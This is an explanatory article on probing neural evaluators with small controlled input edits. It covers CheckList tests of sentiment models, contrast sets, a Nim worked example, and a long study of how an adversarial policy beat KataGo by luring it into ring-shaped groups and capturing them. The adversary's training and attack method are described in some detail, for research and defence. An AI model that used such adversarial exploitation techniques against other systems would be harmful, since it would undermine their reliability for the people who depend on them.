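# Testing neural network evaluators with small, controlled changes to their input

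## What a controlled change to an evaluator's input is

A neural evaluator is a neural network that takes an input and returns a judgement of it. In board games, it takes a position and estimates who is winning. In language work, it takes a piece of text and may return a score for the quality of an answer or a label such as "positive review". Engineers train these networks on very large numbers of examples, and nobody writes down the rules the finished network uses. One way to learn what it responds to is to make a small edit that changes one chosen feature of an input while keeping the other relevant features the same, then compare the two outputs. Researchers have used this method on programs that play Go and chess better than any human, and on networks that grade written answers.

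### Value, policy and search

Many of the game-playing networks in these experiments follow the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Such a network has two outputs, which Zhou and Riis (2022) describe in *Impartial Games*. The *value* is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The *policy* gives each legal move a probability, with the highest probabilities on the moves most worth examining.

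The program supplements these first outputs with a search before it chooses a move. The search repeatedly follows a promising line of moves from the current position to one it has not yet examined, runs the network there, and adds the resulting value to the average for every move along the line. Each round counts as one *visit* (also called a *simulation* or *node*). The search gives more visits to moves that have a good average, a high policy probability, or few visits so far.

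Search can therefore correct a poor first guess. Zhou and Riis give an example from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine built on the AlphaZero design. White could force checkmate in two moves by giving up the queen, but the policy put 61% on a knight move and only 16% on the queen move. After 11 visits the search had switched to the queen move, and after 15 it had found the mate. Because a mistake in the raw output may disappear within a few visits and never lead to a loss, an experimenter who edits a position has to state whether the comparison covers the network's raw output or the output after a given number of visits.

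### What the reader needs of Go and chess

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and takes its stones off the board.

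An *eye* is an empty point, or a small pocket of them, that a group encloses. The opponent may not play on the last point of an eye unless that move captures the group, which requires the group to have no other liberties. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, or *alive*, because the opponent can never fill both at once. A group is *dead* if its owner cannot save it against correct play, even while its stones are still on the board. When neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes, each side may race to capture the other, and in simple cases counting liberties is enough to tell who will win. Adding one stone can turn a living group into a dead one, while adding it a few points away may change nothing, so Go offers many small edits for testing an evaluator.

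Chess engines traditionally state an advantage in *centipawns*, hundredths of a pawn, so +150 means an advantage of a pawn and a half. Leela Chess Zero instead gives an expected result, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a win (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*). The unit matters when subtracting one evaluation from another, because a change from 0 to +200 centipawns turns a level game into one that White should probably win, while an equal change from +900 to +1,100 hardly affects the result.

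### Matched pairs and control edits

Write x for the original input and x′ for the edited one. Together they form a *matched pair*. The *target feature* is the one that the experimenter sets out to change. The *expected response* is the difference that a correct evaluator would show across the pair: none at all, or a change of a known kind. Establishing it is the job of the *reference judge*, which may be a person who can read the position or the text, a stronger program, or a mathematical proof. If f is the evaluator's output, the measured effect of the edit is

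f(x′) − f(x).

This number is hard to interpret on its own, because a network may react to almost any edit. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) illustrate this problem in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models with edited inputs. They ran tweets addressed to airlines through three commercial services that label text as positive, negative or neutral, and through two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives the share of cases in which the output changed after an edit that should not have affected it.

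| Edit to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one place name with another | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Replace a neutral word with another neutral word | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Add a random web link or user handle | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |

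Amazon's service reacted more often to a meaningless web link than to a changed place name, so the place-name test alone doesn't show that it scores some places as better than others. The fairest comparison is with the swap of neutral words, which is the same kind of edit without a place name. The failure rate for place names is higher than the rate for neutral words by only 2.4 percentage points for Amazon and 4.6 for Google, and it is lower for the other three systems. (These differences are rough, because the rows may not cover the same tweets.) The figures are therefore weak evidence about place names in particular, but Ribeiro and colleagues list each rate as a failure in its own right, which is fair for finding bugs because none of these edits should matter.

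The swap of neutral words serves here as a *control edit*: an edit of the same size and kind that leaves the target feature alone. If c is the input after a control edit, the effect that belongs to the feature itself is

[f(x′) − f(x)] − [f(c) − f(x)] = f(x′) − f(c).

One control edit is seldom enough, since it may happen to change something that matters. It is safer to make many and compare the target edit's effect with theirs. Suppose a hundred control edits change a value by between −0.1 and +0.1. If the target edit changes it by 0.05, that could be due to editing alone, even if the control effects average exactly zero. A change of 0.8 would be hard to explain that way.

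The change in the evaluator's output could still come from a second feature that the edit changed by accident. In Go, for example, a stone that kills one group also takes a liberty from any adjacent enemy stones, and the evaluator may be responding to the lost liberty. Each alternative explanation needs its own control edit, which in this case would remove the liberty without killing the group.

### Edits that should change nothing and edits that should

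Ribeiro and colleagues separate two kinds of test. In an *invariance test*, the edit should not change the judgement, as with the place names. In a *directional test*, the edit should change the judgement in a known way, or at least not push it the wrong way. For example, they added a sentence such as "You are lame." to the tweets and counted a failure if the score became more positive by over 0.1. Google's service failed in 34.6% of cases.

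The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers call it metamorphic testing. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains that the tester checks only whether the outputs for the original and edited inputs are related as they should be, not whether either output is correct. This means nobody has to label the inputs first. The tests also work where no human can supply the right answer, because if two outputs contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. Fluri and colleagues use this to test chess engines.

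Invariance tests and directional tests catch different faults. An evaluator that ignores a feature correctly passes the invariance test if the feature is irrelevant, but fails the directional test if the feature matters, because f(x′) − f(x) stays near zero when it should be large. An evaluator that overreacts fails an invariance test whenever the edit should have no effect, but it may pass a directional test because its output moves in the right direction. To catch the overreaction in that case, the reference judge must supply the size of the correct change as well as its direction, which is rarely possible outside solved games.

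A long run of passed invariance tests can therefore mean very little. An evaluator that returned 0.5 for every input would pass them all.

Real networks show both faults. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) described image classifiers as too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task and too insensitive to changes that are relevant. Their reference judge is an "oracle", such as a human observer, and the classifier's label should change exactly when the oracle's label does. They built a classifier whose computation can run backwards and used it to make images in which a person would see the object from one picture, but which had exactly the same thousand class scores as a picture of a different object.

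Making an evaluator less sensitive to meaningless changes can make it more likely to miss meaningful ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that classifiers of handwritten digits that better resisted small meaningless changes disagreed more often with human labellers about edits designed to change the digit. An evaluator that improves only on invariance tests may therefore have become worse overall.

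### A worked example: Nim

Nim is simple enough that anyone can compute the true value of a position, so the reference judge is a proof. The game starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

Adding the heap sizes in binary, column by column and without carrying, gives the *nim-sum*, which shows who is winning. If it is 0, the player to move loses against correct play; otherwise the player to move can win. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary. Each column holds two ones, so the nim-sum is 0 and the player to move loses. Heaps of 1, 2 and 2 are 01, 10 and 10, so the nim-sum is 01, or 1. The player to move wins by taking the single counter and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the other heap.

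Reordering the heaps from (1,2,3) to (3,1,2) is an invariance test. The game is the same, so f(x′) − f(x) should be 0. Removing one counter from the heap of 3 is a directional test. The removal is an edit to the input, not a move in the game, so the same player is to move before and after. A perfect value output goes from −1 to 1, so f(x′) − f(x) should be 2.

Suppose a network has learned a shortcut and rates every position with an even number of counters as lost and every position with an odd number as won. It passes both tests, because (1,2,3) has six counters in any order and (1,2,2) has five. A control edit that removes one counter without changing who wins can expose the shortcut. No such edit exists for (1,2,3), because any change to a single heap changes the nim-sum from zero. In (1,2,2), removing the heap of 1 leaves (2,2), which is lost, but taking one counter from a heap of 2 leaves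 (1,1,2), which is still won. That position has four counters, so the network wrongly rates it as lost.

| Position | Nim-sum | Truth for the player to move | Output of the odd-or-even shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2,3) | 0 | loss | loss |
| (3,1,2) | 0 | loss | loss |
| (1,2,2) | 1 | win | win |
| (2,2), after the target edit | 0 | loss | loss |
| (1,1,2), after the control edit | 2 | win | loss |

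Starting from (1,2,2), the target edit lowers a correct evaluator's output by 2, and the control edit leaves it unchanged. Both edits lower the shortcut's output by 2. The corrected effect f(x′) − f(c) is therefore −2 for the correct evaluator and 0 for the shortcut, although the uncorrected effect of the target edit is the same for both.

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style networks on larger versions of this game. The value output picked the right winner in about 90% of positions with five heaps, somewhat over 60% with six, and about half with seven, which is no better than guessing. Two of their five-heap positions can be read as a matched pair. In the starting position, (1,3,5,7,9), the only winning move is to take the whole heap of nine, and the policy gave that move 97.9%. Removing two counters from the heap of seven gives (1,3,5,5,9), where the player to move can still win, but only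 by taking seven counters from the heap of nine. The policy put 97.4% on taking eight, a losing move. The value output correctly rated the position after that move as lost, at −0.99, so the network's two outputs were inconsistent.

Search did not correct the program's mistake here. After 65,536 visits, the right move had received only one (0.0015%), and the program still did not favor it after more than four million.

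The policy's mistake on the edited position could come from unfamiliarity, so the pair does not show that the policy ignores the heap of seven. Every training game began from (1,3,5,7,9), so that position came up far more often in training than the edited one. Zhou and Riis discuss the positions as separate cases and offer no control edit. A suitable control would take one counter each from the heaps of one and three, giving (0,2,5,7,9). This position is also two counters away from the start, but taking all nine still wins. If the policy failed there too, the change of winning move could not fully explain the mistake.

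Even reordering the heaps, which doesn't affect the game, needs some care. The network in these experiments reads the heaps one after another, and Zhou and Riis acknowledge that this makes it sensitive to their order. Their heaps start at 1, 3, 5 and so on, and can only shrink, so play on a three-heap board can reach (1,2,3) and (1,3,2) but never (3,1,2). A network that misjudged (3,1,2) would be failing on an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in its training, which is a different and less surprising fault than depending on order among familiar positions.

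### Earlier forms and neighbouring methods

Linguists used matched pairs long before anyone trained a neural network. A *minimal pair* is two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, such as *pat* and *bat*, and linguists take it as proof that the language treats the two sounds as distinct. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to testing language models. Experts made small edits by hand to items from ten existing test collections, usually changing the right answer. An original item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a model gets credit only if it answers every item in the set correctly.

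Average accuracy can hide how often a model fails when its input changes slightly. One model classified 93.8% of film reviews correctly but only 84.2% of the edited reviews, and it got both reviews right in 77.8% of pairs. A program that analyses sentence structure did far worse, getting both sentences right in 17.3% of pairs. In one pair, it had to decide whether "with" belongs to "demanded" or to "talks" in "They demanded talks with great urgency" and in the same sentence ending "with local US commanders". The low score shows that it mostly gave the same answer whatever followed "with".

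Gardner and colleagues also checked whether the edited items were harder. People scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so difficulty explains almost none of the model's drop on the reviews. On a collection of reading-comprehension questions, people's scores fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so difficulty probably explains part of the model's 15-point drop. Contrast sets can reveal a model's errors close to a given input, but they can't rule out others because no expert can write every possible edit.

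*AutoTestForge* (2025) describes uses of CheckList in machine translation, hate-speech detection and clinical medicine, and lists the labour of designing templates as one of the method's drawbacks. *Beyond Value* (2022) adapted CheckList to test agents that plan ahead.

Adversarial examples resemble matched pairs but are made differently. An attacker searches for inputs that one particular model gets wrong, usually by changing an input until the model's decision flips while the right answer stays the same. An unconstrained search may alter many features at once, so a successful attack proves that the model can fail but doesn't show which feature caused the failure. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing because an editor who watches a model's outputs starts to tailor the edits to that model's quirks.

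Another approach is to record a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and train a separate classifier to predict a concept from them. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) found many human chess concepts this way, but cautions that the method measures correlation, not causation. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) shows that this correlation can mislead. In the network of the chess engine Stockfish, classifiers detected a bishop-pair advantage (only one side has two bishops) and a knight-pair advantage about equally well. Retraining the network without bishop-pair positions lowered its Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, by 21.7 points, while retraining it without knight-pair positions lowered the rating by 10.0. A concept can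 therefore matter much less to play than the ease of detecting it suggests. Editing the input is an intervention, so with proper controls, a difference in output shows that the edited feature had an effect. To find where in the network the effect arises, which the edit alone does not show, researchers copy activations from the run on one input into the run on another, a technique called activation patching.

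## Breaking a ring of stones: what edited Go positions showed about KataGo

KataGo, a Go program that David Wu published in 2019, learned the game by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. By 2022 it was the strongest Go program available to the public. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat it. Their program won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo plays much better than the best humans. It won by capturing a *cyclic group*, a large group of connected stones that forms a closed ring. For most of such a game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. To test whether the ring caused the mistake, Wang and colleagues edited a few positions to break it while changing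 as little else as possible.

Their results are for KataGo's 2022 networks. Wu has since added ring positions to the training, and a network from May 2023 beat the original opponent in 94.1% of games even without search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website.

### How the weakness came to light

The opposing program, or *adversary*, also combined a network with search, but it trained against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than a copy of itself. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Search normally models the opponent as choosing moves the way the program itself does. Wang and colleagues instead had the adversary draw KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy output, so its search could take advantage of mistakes that a good player would not make. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position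 but had no access to the network's internal numbers. It trained first against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it was winning often enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to KataGo with more visits.

The first adversary trained with this procedure won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the automatic scoring rules put the adversary ahead. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still change the result, then trained a new adversary against the patched version. The new adversary, which took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, learned to exploit the rings of stones. It won all 1,000 of its games against KataGo without search. Using only 600 visits per move itself, it also won 82% of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 at ten million. It is still a weak player. An author who was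 new to Go beat it, and it ranked at around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade, on a public server.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which the adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, slowly surrounds the ring from outside, and then captures it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur (6 dan) on the team, analysed one such game in *Game analysis*, on the project's website. On move 20 the adversary began to set up a small group that any player would have taken for dead. From move 74 it used those stones to help surround KataGo's stones, which by then were closing into a loop. KataGo failed to save the ring and lost by 83.5 points, though at any time before move 189 it could have saved it with moves that Pelrine thinks a person might find after a few months of playing.

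In a different game, which KataGo played at 4,096 visits, its estimate of its own winning chances swung back and forth before the end. The estimate was 91% on move 248, below 1% on move 250, and above 99% by move 254. It fell below 1% again on move 266, returned to 99% on move 268, and was below 1% on move 272, one move before the adversary took the ring.

More search only sometimes corrected the mistake. The team's Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo ranked a losing move first in all ten positions at 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight of them at 500,000. The later adversary set deeper traps. In five positions from games that this adversary won against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits. The network's initial evaluation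 of these positions was so wrong that search could not reliably correct it, which is a good reason to examine the network without search.

### Why the lost games did not identify the cause

Every one of these lost games had a ring or a near-ring in it, but the games shared other features too. The captured groups were large, had enemy stones both inside and outside them, and arose from strange openings that would rarely have come up when KataGo played itself. Any of these features could have misled the network.

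About 220 million steps into its training, the adversary was already beating KataGo without search by capturing large groups that had run short of liberties, usually in the middle of many single stones that KataGo could have taken. Most of those groups were not rings. The adversary came to rely mainly on rings only after about 270 million steps. KataGo therefore misjudged some large groups that were not rings, and a ring in a lost game does not show that the ring caused the loss.

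Wu had suggested that programs like KataGo have trouble with groups of stones that form a ring. Editing is a good way to test this because removing one link from a ring leaves the group connected, so the opponent still has to capture all of it or none of it. If the editor chooses the link well, the group also keeps the same liberties and prospects of survival. Cutting the ring is then an invariance test, with the ring as the target feature.

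### The four pairs

Wang and colleagues made three pairs in which the edit changes the ring, and a control pair in which it does not.

| Source of the position | Edit | Effect on the ring | True state of the group | KataGo's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand | Swap the colours of two adjacent stones | Breaks it | Dead | Changes "dramatically" in many checkpoints |
| A game between an author and KataGo | Swap the colour of one stone | Breaks it | Dead | Changes "dramatically" in many checkpoints |
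| Adapted from a game between the adversary and KataGo | Move one stone by one point | Leaves a gap that a later move could close | Alive | Not given |
| Control, derived from the same adversary game | Change where the latest stone stands | None, since the ring is already broken | Not given | Not given |

The constructed position is the easiest to check because it leaves the players few possible moves. Its edit does not change the score, the liberties of any stone, which groups live or die, or the best moves that follow. The same is true of the edit to the real game, except that the score may shift by up to one point. That shift could justify a tiny change in the predicted final score, but not a large change in the estimated chance of winning, because the same player is winning in both versions.

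In the position with the living ring, none of these things changes, including the score. That position needed one further adjustment because KataGo had completed the ring with its most recent move, and the network's input includes recent moves as well as the stones on the board. Wang and colleagues therefore gave KataGo a different last move nearby that also connected its stones, so that the latest move was not at one of the edited points. In the control pair, the edited stone is itself the latest move, and the edit changes neither the state of the game nor the broken ring.

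The authors themselves served as the reference judges, and they credit Pelrine with the Go side of the work on activations. They offer no proof and describe no check by an outside player or program. Another strong program would not have helped much, because Wu tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which other teams had built on the same design, and all of them misjudged the positions badly. A reader can confirm the liberties by counting, but judging whether a group is dead takes more skill. The hardest claim to verify is that "the best moves are the same", above all in a real game with many options left. A mistake about the second-best move would not explain the result, though. For that, the edit would have to turn a lost position into a won one, or the reverse, and a player of Pelrine's strength is unlikely to have missed that.

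A bigger gap is that Wang and colleagues give no win-rate estimates for any of the pairs. They write that "many" checkpoints (saved versions of the network from different points in its training) changed their evaluation dramatically, but not how many, which ones, or by how much. The swings between 99% and 1% quoted above can't replace these estimates because they come from successive moves in a game and include search. The paper also omits the evaluations for the control pair, so readers can't subtract the effect of editing itself from the effect of breaking the ring.

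Wu gave separate evidence in early 2023, in a comment on an online essay, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The essay's author doubted that rings could fully explain the misjudgements, because KataGo copes well with simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu answered that it copes unless there is a large ring. He reported that in many positions from the adversary's games, the misjudgement went away once he edited the board to break the ring, even when the stones inside remained surrounded. A ring can be broken this way with a *crosscut*, a square of four stones in which each colour holds two opposite corners. Neither colour connects through it, so the ring is open but the stones inside cannot get out. He also found that it made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the group inside.

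Wu gave one illustration and no count of positions, in a forum comment rather than a published experiment. But he is not one of the paper's authors, and his edits address two explanations that the four pairs leave open, the enclosed stones and the location of the liberties. Together with the constructed and real-game pairs, his edits make a good case that the ring itself misled KataGo's evaluation in these positions. This material is not enough to work out how often that happens or how large the error is on average.

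### Comparing activations layer by layer

The pairs also let Wang and colleagues look for where in the network the mistake arises. KataGo's network passes a position through a long series of layers. In the version they attacked, which they call Latest, each main layer has 256 *channels*, and each channel holds one activation for every point of the 19-by-19 board. They recorded the activations in the input layer, the next forty layers, and a final layer.

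They made two kinds of comparison, both without search. One was between networks. They took nine checkpoints at intervals of roughly 250 million training steps, with Latest in the middle, and gave all nine the real-game position with its ring intact. The last two, cp559 and cp580, came from the period after Wu had added ring positions to the training, and they handled some of these positions better. For each layer, the difference between a checkpoint and Latest was

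D = max |a(checkpoint) − a(Latest)| / max |a(Latest)|,

where a stands for the activations in that layer and the maximum runs over all of them. Dividing by Latest's largest activation is necessary because activations grow from layer to layer, and without it the late layers would show the largest differences whatever happened.

The networks differed little up to about layer 11. After that, cp580 began to diverge from Latest, clearly from about layer 16 and most sharply at layers 21 and 22. When Wang and colleagues averaged the activations within each channel before comparing them, both retrained checkpoints separated from the rest after layer 21. The retrained checkpoints had drifted further than the other checkpoints, which are a sensible control because they lie up to a billion training steps from Latest and show how far a network drifts through ordinary training alone.

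Wang and colleagues infer from this that KataGo's misjudgement arises in the later layers, perhaps around layer 21. The inference is shaky. Retraining may correct an error in a later layer than the one that produces it, so the layers that changed most did not necessarily cause the error. It is also unclear whether the change relates to rings, because the published curves cover only the position with the ring intact. If cp580 differed from Latest just as much on the broken ring, or on an ordinary opening, the curves would show only that retraining altered the later layers in general.

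The other comparison was between the two positions of a pair in the same network. In the real-game pair, Latest's activations for the two positions were fairly similar at layer 25, but two or three channels differed strongly at layer 26, especially those labeled M4 and K15. These two channels also differed between cp580 and Latest on the intact ring. In both channels, the difference between the two positions covered the whole board, although the edit had changed only one stone.

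Channels M4 and K15 also showed the largest differences in the constructed pair, but with the opposite sign. Wang and colleagues found that the sign depended on whose turn it was. The two channels stood out less in the pair with the living ring, and not at all in the control pair.

### What the two channels could be tracking

Wang and colleagues singled out channels M4 and K15 after looking at the activations, and some of the 256 channels will always differ more than others. But the same two channels stood out across pairs, which is unlikely to be chance because there are 32,640 ways to choose two channels out of 256. They might also differ most because they react strongly to almost any edit. The control pair rules this out for only one edit.

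However, that control edit does not closely match the two pairs with the clearest results. It only moved a stone, whereas those pairs changed a stone's colour, which takes a stone from one side and gives it to the other. A closer control would change the colour of a stone in the real-game position whose colour affects neither the ring nor the state of the game. A few dozen such changes would show how much M4 and K15 normally vary.

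The result for the living ring is ambiguous for a different reason. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference was fainter because the group really was safe, so the false impression of safety added little. But this edit left a gap that one more move could close, and in discussing games that the adversary lost, they remark that KataGo's network probably still treats a ring with one stone missing as a ring. If so, the edit was too weak to test the effect of breaking the ring. Cutting a living ring permanently, with an enemy stone, would help to decide between these explanations.

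Alternatively, M4 and K15 may simply represent who is winning, and have nothing to do with rings as such. A channel that changes at every point of the board after an edit to one stone must carry some information about the whole position. The value output is from the perspective of the player to move, so a channel with the same information would change sign with the turn, as these two do. It would differ strongly within the constructed and real-game pairs, where the evaluation changed dramatically, only a little where the group was safe in any case, and not at all in the control pair if the evaluation there stayed the same. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of another Go program, Leela Zero, found regular patterns in which the network stores global facts about the game.

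The missing win rates would help separate the two explanations. If Latest gave both versions of the living ring the same winning chance, the faint difference in M4 and K15 would be hard to explain by a change in who seemed to be winning, and the ring would be the better explanation. If the winning chance moved a little, the faint difference is what the simpler account predicts. A more direct test would use a new pair of positions with no ring, where the edit kills an ordinary group and so changes who is winning. If M4 and K15 changed there as well, they would be following the expected result of the game.

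Even if these channels perfectly matched the presence of a ring, that wouldn't show whether they contribute to the bad evaluation or only reflect it. Wang and colleagues lean towards the second possibility. They note that the networks had already diverged several layers before layer 26, and that the two channels may be strongly affected by the problem without being its root. They recommend studying the channels further and perhaps intervening on them. An obvious intervention is to copy the values of M4 and K15 from the run on the broken ring into the run on the intact one (activation patching) and see whether KataGo's evaluation of the intact ring improves.

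## Why rings of stones misled KataGo: the liberty-counting explanation and its tests

Breaking the ring corrected KataGo's evaluation in several positions, which is good evidence that the ring caused the mistake. David Wu has proposed an explanation for how a ring could mislead a network that judges most other large groups well. He thinks the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This method works on any group whose branches all end. In a large ring, the totals keep going round, so the network counts the same liberties again and evaluates a doomed group as safe.

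### How a running count goes wrong

The KataGo networks of 2022 are *convolutional*. At each step, such a network computes new activations for a point of the board from the previous activations of that point and its eight immediate neighbours. If a network consists only of such steps, information travels one point per step, so information about an empty point at one end of a long group takes many steps to reach the other end. Wu compares this to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. Training determines what information is passed on, by adjusting each layer separately with small changes that improve the final predictions.

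One method the network could easily learn from such training is a running count of liberties. At each stone, the method takes the count from the eastern neighbour, adds any liberty of the stone's own, and passes the result to the western neighbour. It does the same in the opposite direction. In Wu's example, a stone receives a count of three from the east and has an empty point directly to its north, so it passes a count of four to the west. Adding the counts from every side to the stone's own liberties gives the total for the whole group. This total is correct for a group that branches like a tree, because the count of each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route.

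A made-up example, not based on measurements of KataGo, shows how a ring changes the count. In a line of sixteen stones, suppose three stones each touch a different empty point and the other thirteen touch none. For a stone with no liberty of its own, the counts arriving from its two sides add up to three, and the total stays at three because the stones at the ends have nothing more to pass on. Now suppose the same stones form a ring around the edge of a five-by-five square, again with three liberties. After sixteen steps, the clockwise count has passed through every stone once and reached three, and so has the anticlockwise count. Together they give the stone a total of six, and both counts continue around the ring.

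| Steps | Line: total | Ring: clockwise | Ring: anticlockwise | Ring: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 32 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

A real network probably doesn't keep such a simple total, and Wu says he is oversimplifying. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he describes the method more loosely as walking along the group in every direction and counting eyes, liberties or both. If the network counts two eyes, or more liberties than the neighbouring groups have, it treats the group as safe. He adds that small loops cause no trouble, because a few steps cover the ring of stones around a one-point eye and the shape appears in practically every game.

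Large rings are so rare that the method is nearly always good enough. Wu estimates that a large ring whose safety is in doubt occurs naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. To handle these rings, the network would have to track where each count came from, or which part of the loop it had already covered. That would use more of its capacity and improve almost none of its predictions.

KataGo does not count liberties from nothing, which complicates this account. Wang and colleagues note that a hand-written routine supplies liberty counts in the network's input, because Go programs sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to run out of liberties. But the routine probably cannot supply every number. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the input has 22 yes-or-no features for each point, which also have to cover the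 stones, recent moves and other information. That leaves room to mark only a few different liberty counts, while a large ring may have a dozen liberties or more. A group's safety also depends on its eyes, which Wu's looser version includes. The literal claim that KataGo counts *liberties* twice is therefore the least secure part of the hypothesis, since the network might instead be adding up eyes or some general measure of safety.

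Wu allowed that he might have the details wrong. He was over 70% confident in the broader claim that convolution and the scarcity of large rings in the training games are together the main reason for the weakness.

### What positions A, B and C exclude

The drawing accompanying Wu's own edits shows three positions, A, B and C. In each, one group surrounds an enemy group that cannot escape, but the surrounding group links back to itself only in A. KataGo consistently misjudged positions like A and judged positions like B and C correctly, regardless of where most of the surrounding group's liberties were.

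The edits test several explanations at once, since each predicts a different set of mistakes.

| Possible cause of the mistake | What KataGo should misjudge | Fit with Wu's report |
|---|---|---|
| A surrounded enemy group confuses the network | A, B and C | No |
| Liberties on the inside confuse it | Positions with shared liberties, but not those with outside liberties | No |
| A running count goes round the loop | A only, wherever the liberties are | Yes |
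| The network has learned that large rings are safe | A only, wherever the liberties are | Yes |

The last explanation is that KataGo learned the rule "large rings live", which involves no counting. Go players distinguish real eyes from *false* ones. An eye is false if the opponent can threaten to capture some of the stones around it, so that the owner eventually has to fill it in to keep them connected. In a ring, the stones on either side of such an eye are also connected the long way round, so the opponent cannot cut them apart and the owner never has to fill the eye. Two apparently false eyes can then keep the whole group alive, which players call a two-headed dragon. Wu points out that large rings in ordinary games are often alive for such reasons, so a network that learned this rule would usually be right about them. It would also fail on A and succeed on B and C, just as a network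 with a faulty count would.

Varying the number of liberties would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a ring is racing to capture an enemy group that has eight liberties, and neither group has an eye. An experimenter could add liberties to the ring one at a time, do the same for a version with the ring cut open, and record when the network begins to favour each. It should begin to favour the open version at about eight liberties. If the network counts each of the ring's liberties twice, it should begin to favour the ring at about four. If it has instead learned that rings are safe, it should favour the ring at almost any number. Nobody seems to have published such a series, although Wu made suitable positions for a different purpose, described below.

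### Other programs with the same weakness

Wu's checks on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo showed that the weakness is not unique to KataGo. He mentions in *Ars Technica article about go* that he had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a couple of years before the adversary's games drew attention to rings, and had found that such programs often misjudge two-headed dragons. This makes it less likely that he focused on rings only because they kept appearing in those games.

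Wang and colleagues found that the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates probably understate the two programs' weakness, because the adversary must first lead its opponent into building a ring, and it chose its moves as if the opponent would reply like KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, who could adapt to his opponent, learned the attack from the game records and beat Leela Zero by hand when it was set to 100,000 visits per move.

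Several programs share the weakness, which fits Wu's hypothesis but cannot confirm the part about convolution. These programs all use convolutional networks and all learned by playing against themselves, so either property, or both, could be responsible.

### Training on rings

If the faulty method survived because large rings were rare, more rings in the training games should weaken it. In December 2022 Wu arranged for about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from ring positions. He selected positions from the adversary's games and added variants by hand. In these, the same group had a different number of liberties, or a different number of eyes that look false but count as real. The variants are matched pairs used for training. Because the ring stays the same while the right answer changes, the network cannot do well by replacing the rule "large rings are safe" with "large rings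 are doomed".

The effect took months to build up. In another forum thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a poster who appears to be Wu called an early retrained network "probably still quite exploitable". He expected the network to learn final positions first, where the ring's capture is settled, and then the moves that lead up to them.

By May 2023 the original attack had largely stopped working. Wang and colleagues compared two KataGo networks of the same design, one from just before retraining and one from after it. The adversary had won all 50 games against the earlier network, which played at 200 visits. It won 118 of 2,000 games against the retrained network when KataGo played without search, and none of 400 when KataGo searched. These results support the rarity part of the hypothesis and show that a convolutional network can learn to handle at least some large rings. They provide little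 evidence about counting, because a network that had simply taken large rings to be safe would also have improved.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% (188 of 400 games) at 4,096 visits and 17.5% (7 of 40) at 100,000. According to *Early adversarial training*, the main visible change was that the ring had moved from a corner of the board to the middle of one side. A convolution performs the same calculation at every point, so moving the ring should make little difference in itself, except close to the edge. The new rings probably differed in some other way that affected the network.

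In an online discussion under *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists several ways in which fights around a ring can differ, which are the size of the ring, whether it contains an eye and how large the eye is, whether the enclosed group is alive, and how many liberties each group has. These combine into a very large number of possible fights. A network that had learned to count liberties correctly around any loop should have improved on all of them together. KataGo improved on some and remained weak on others, so it more likely learned about particular families of rings.

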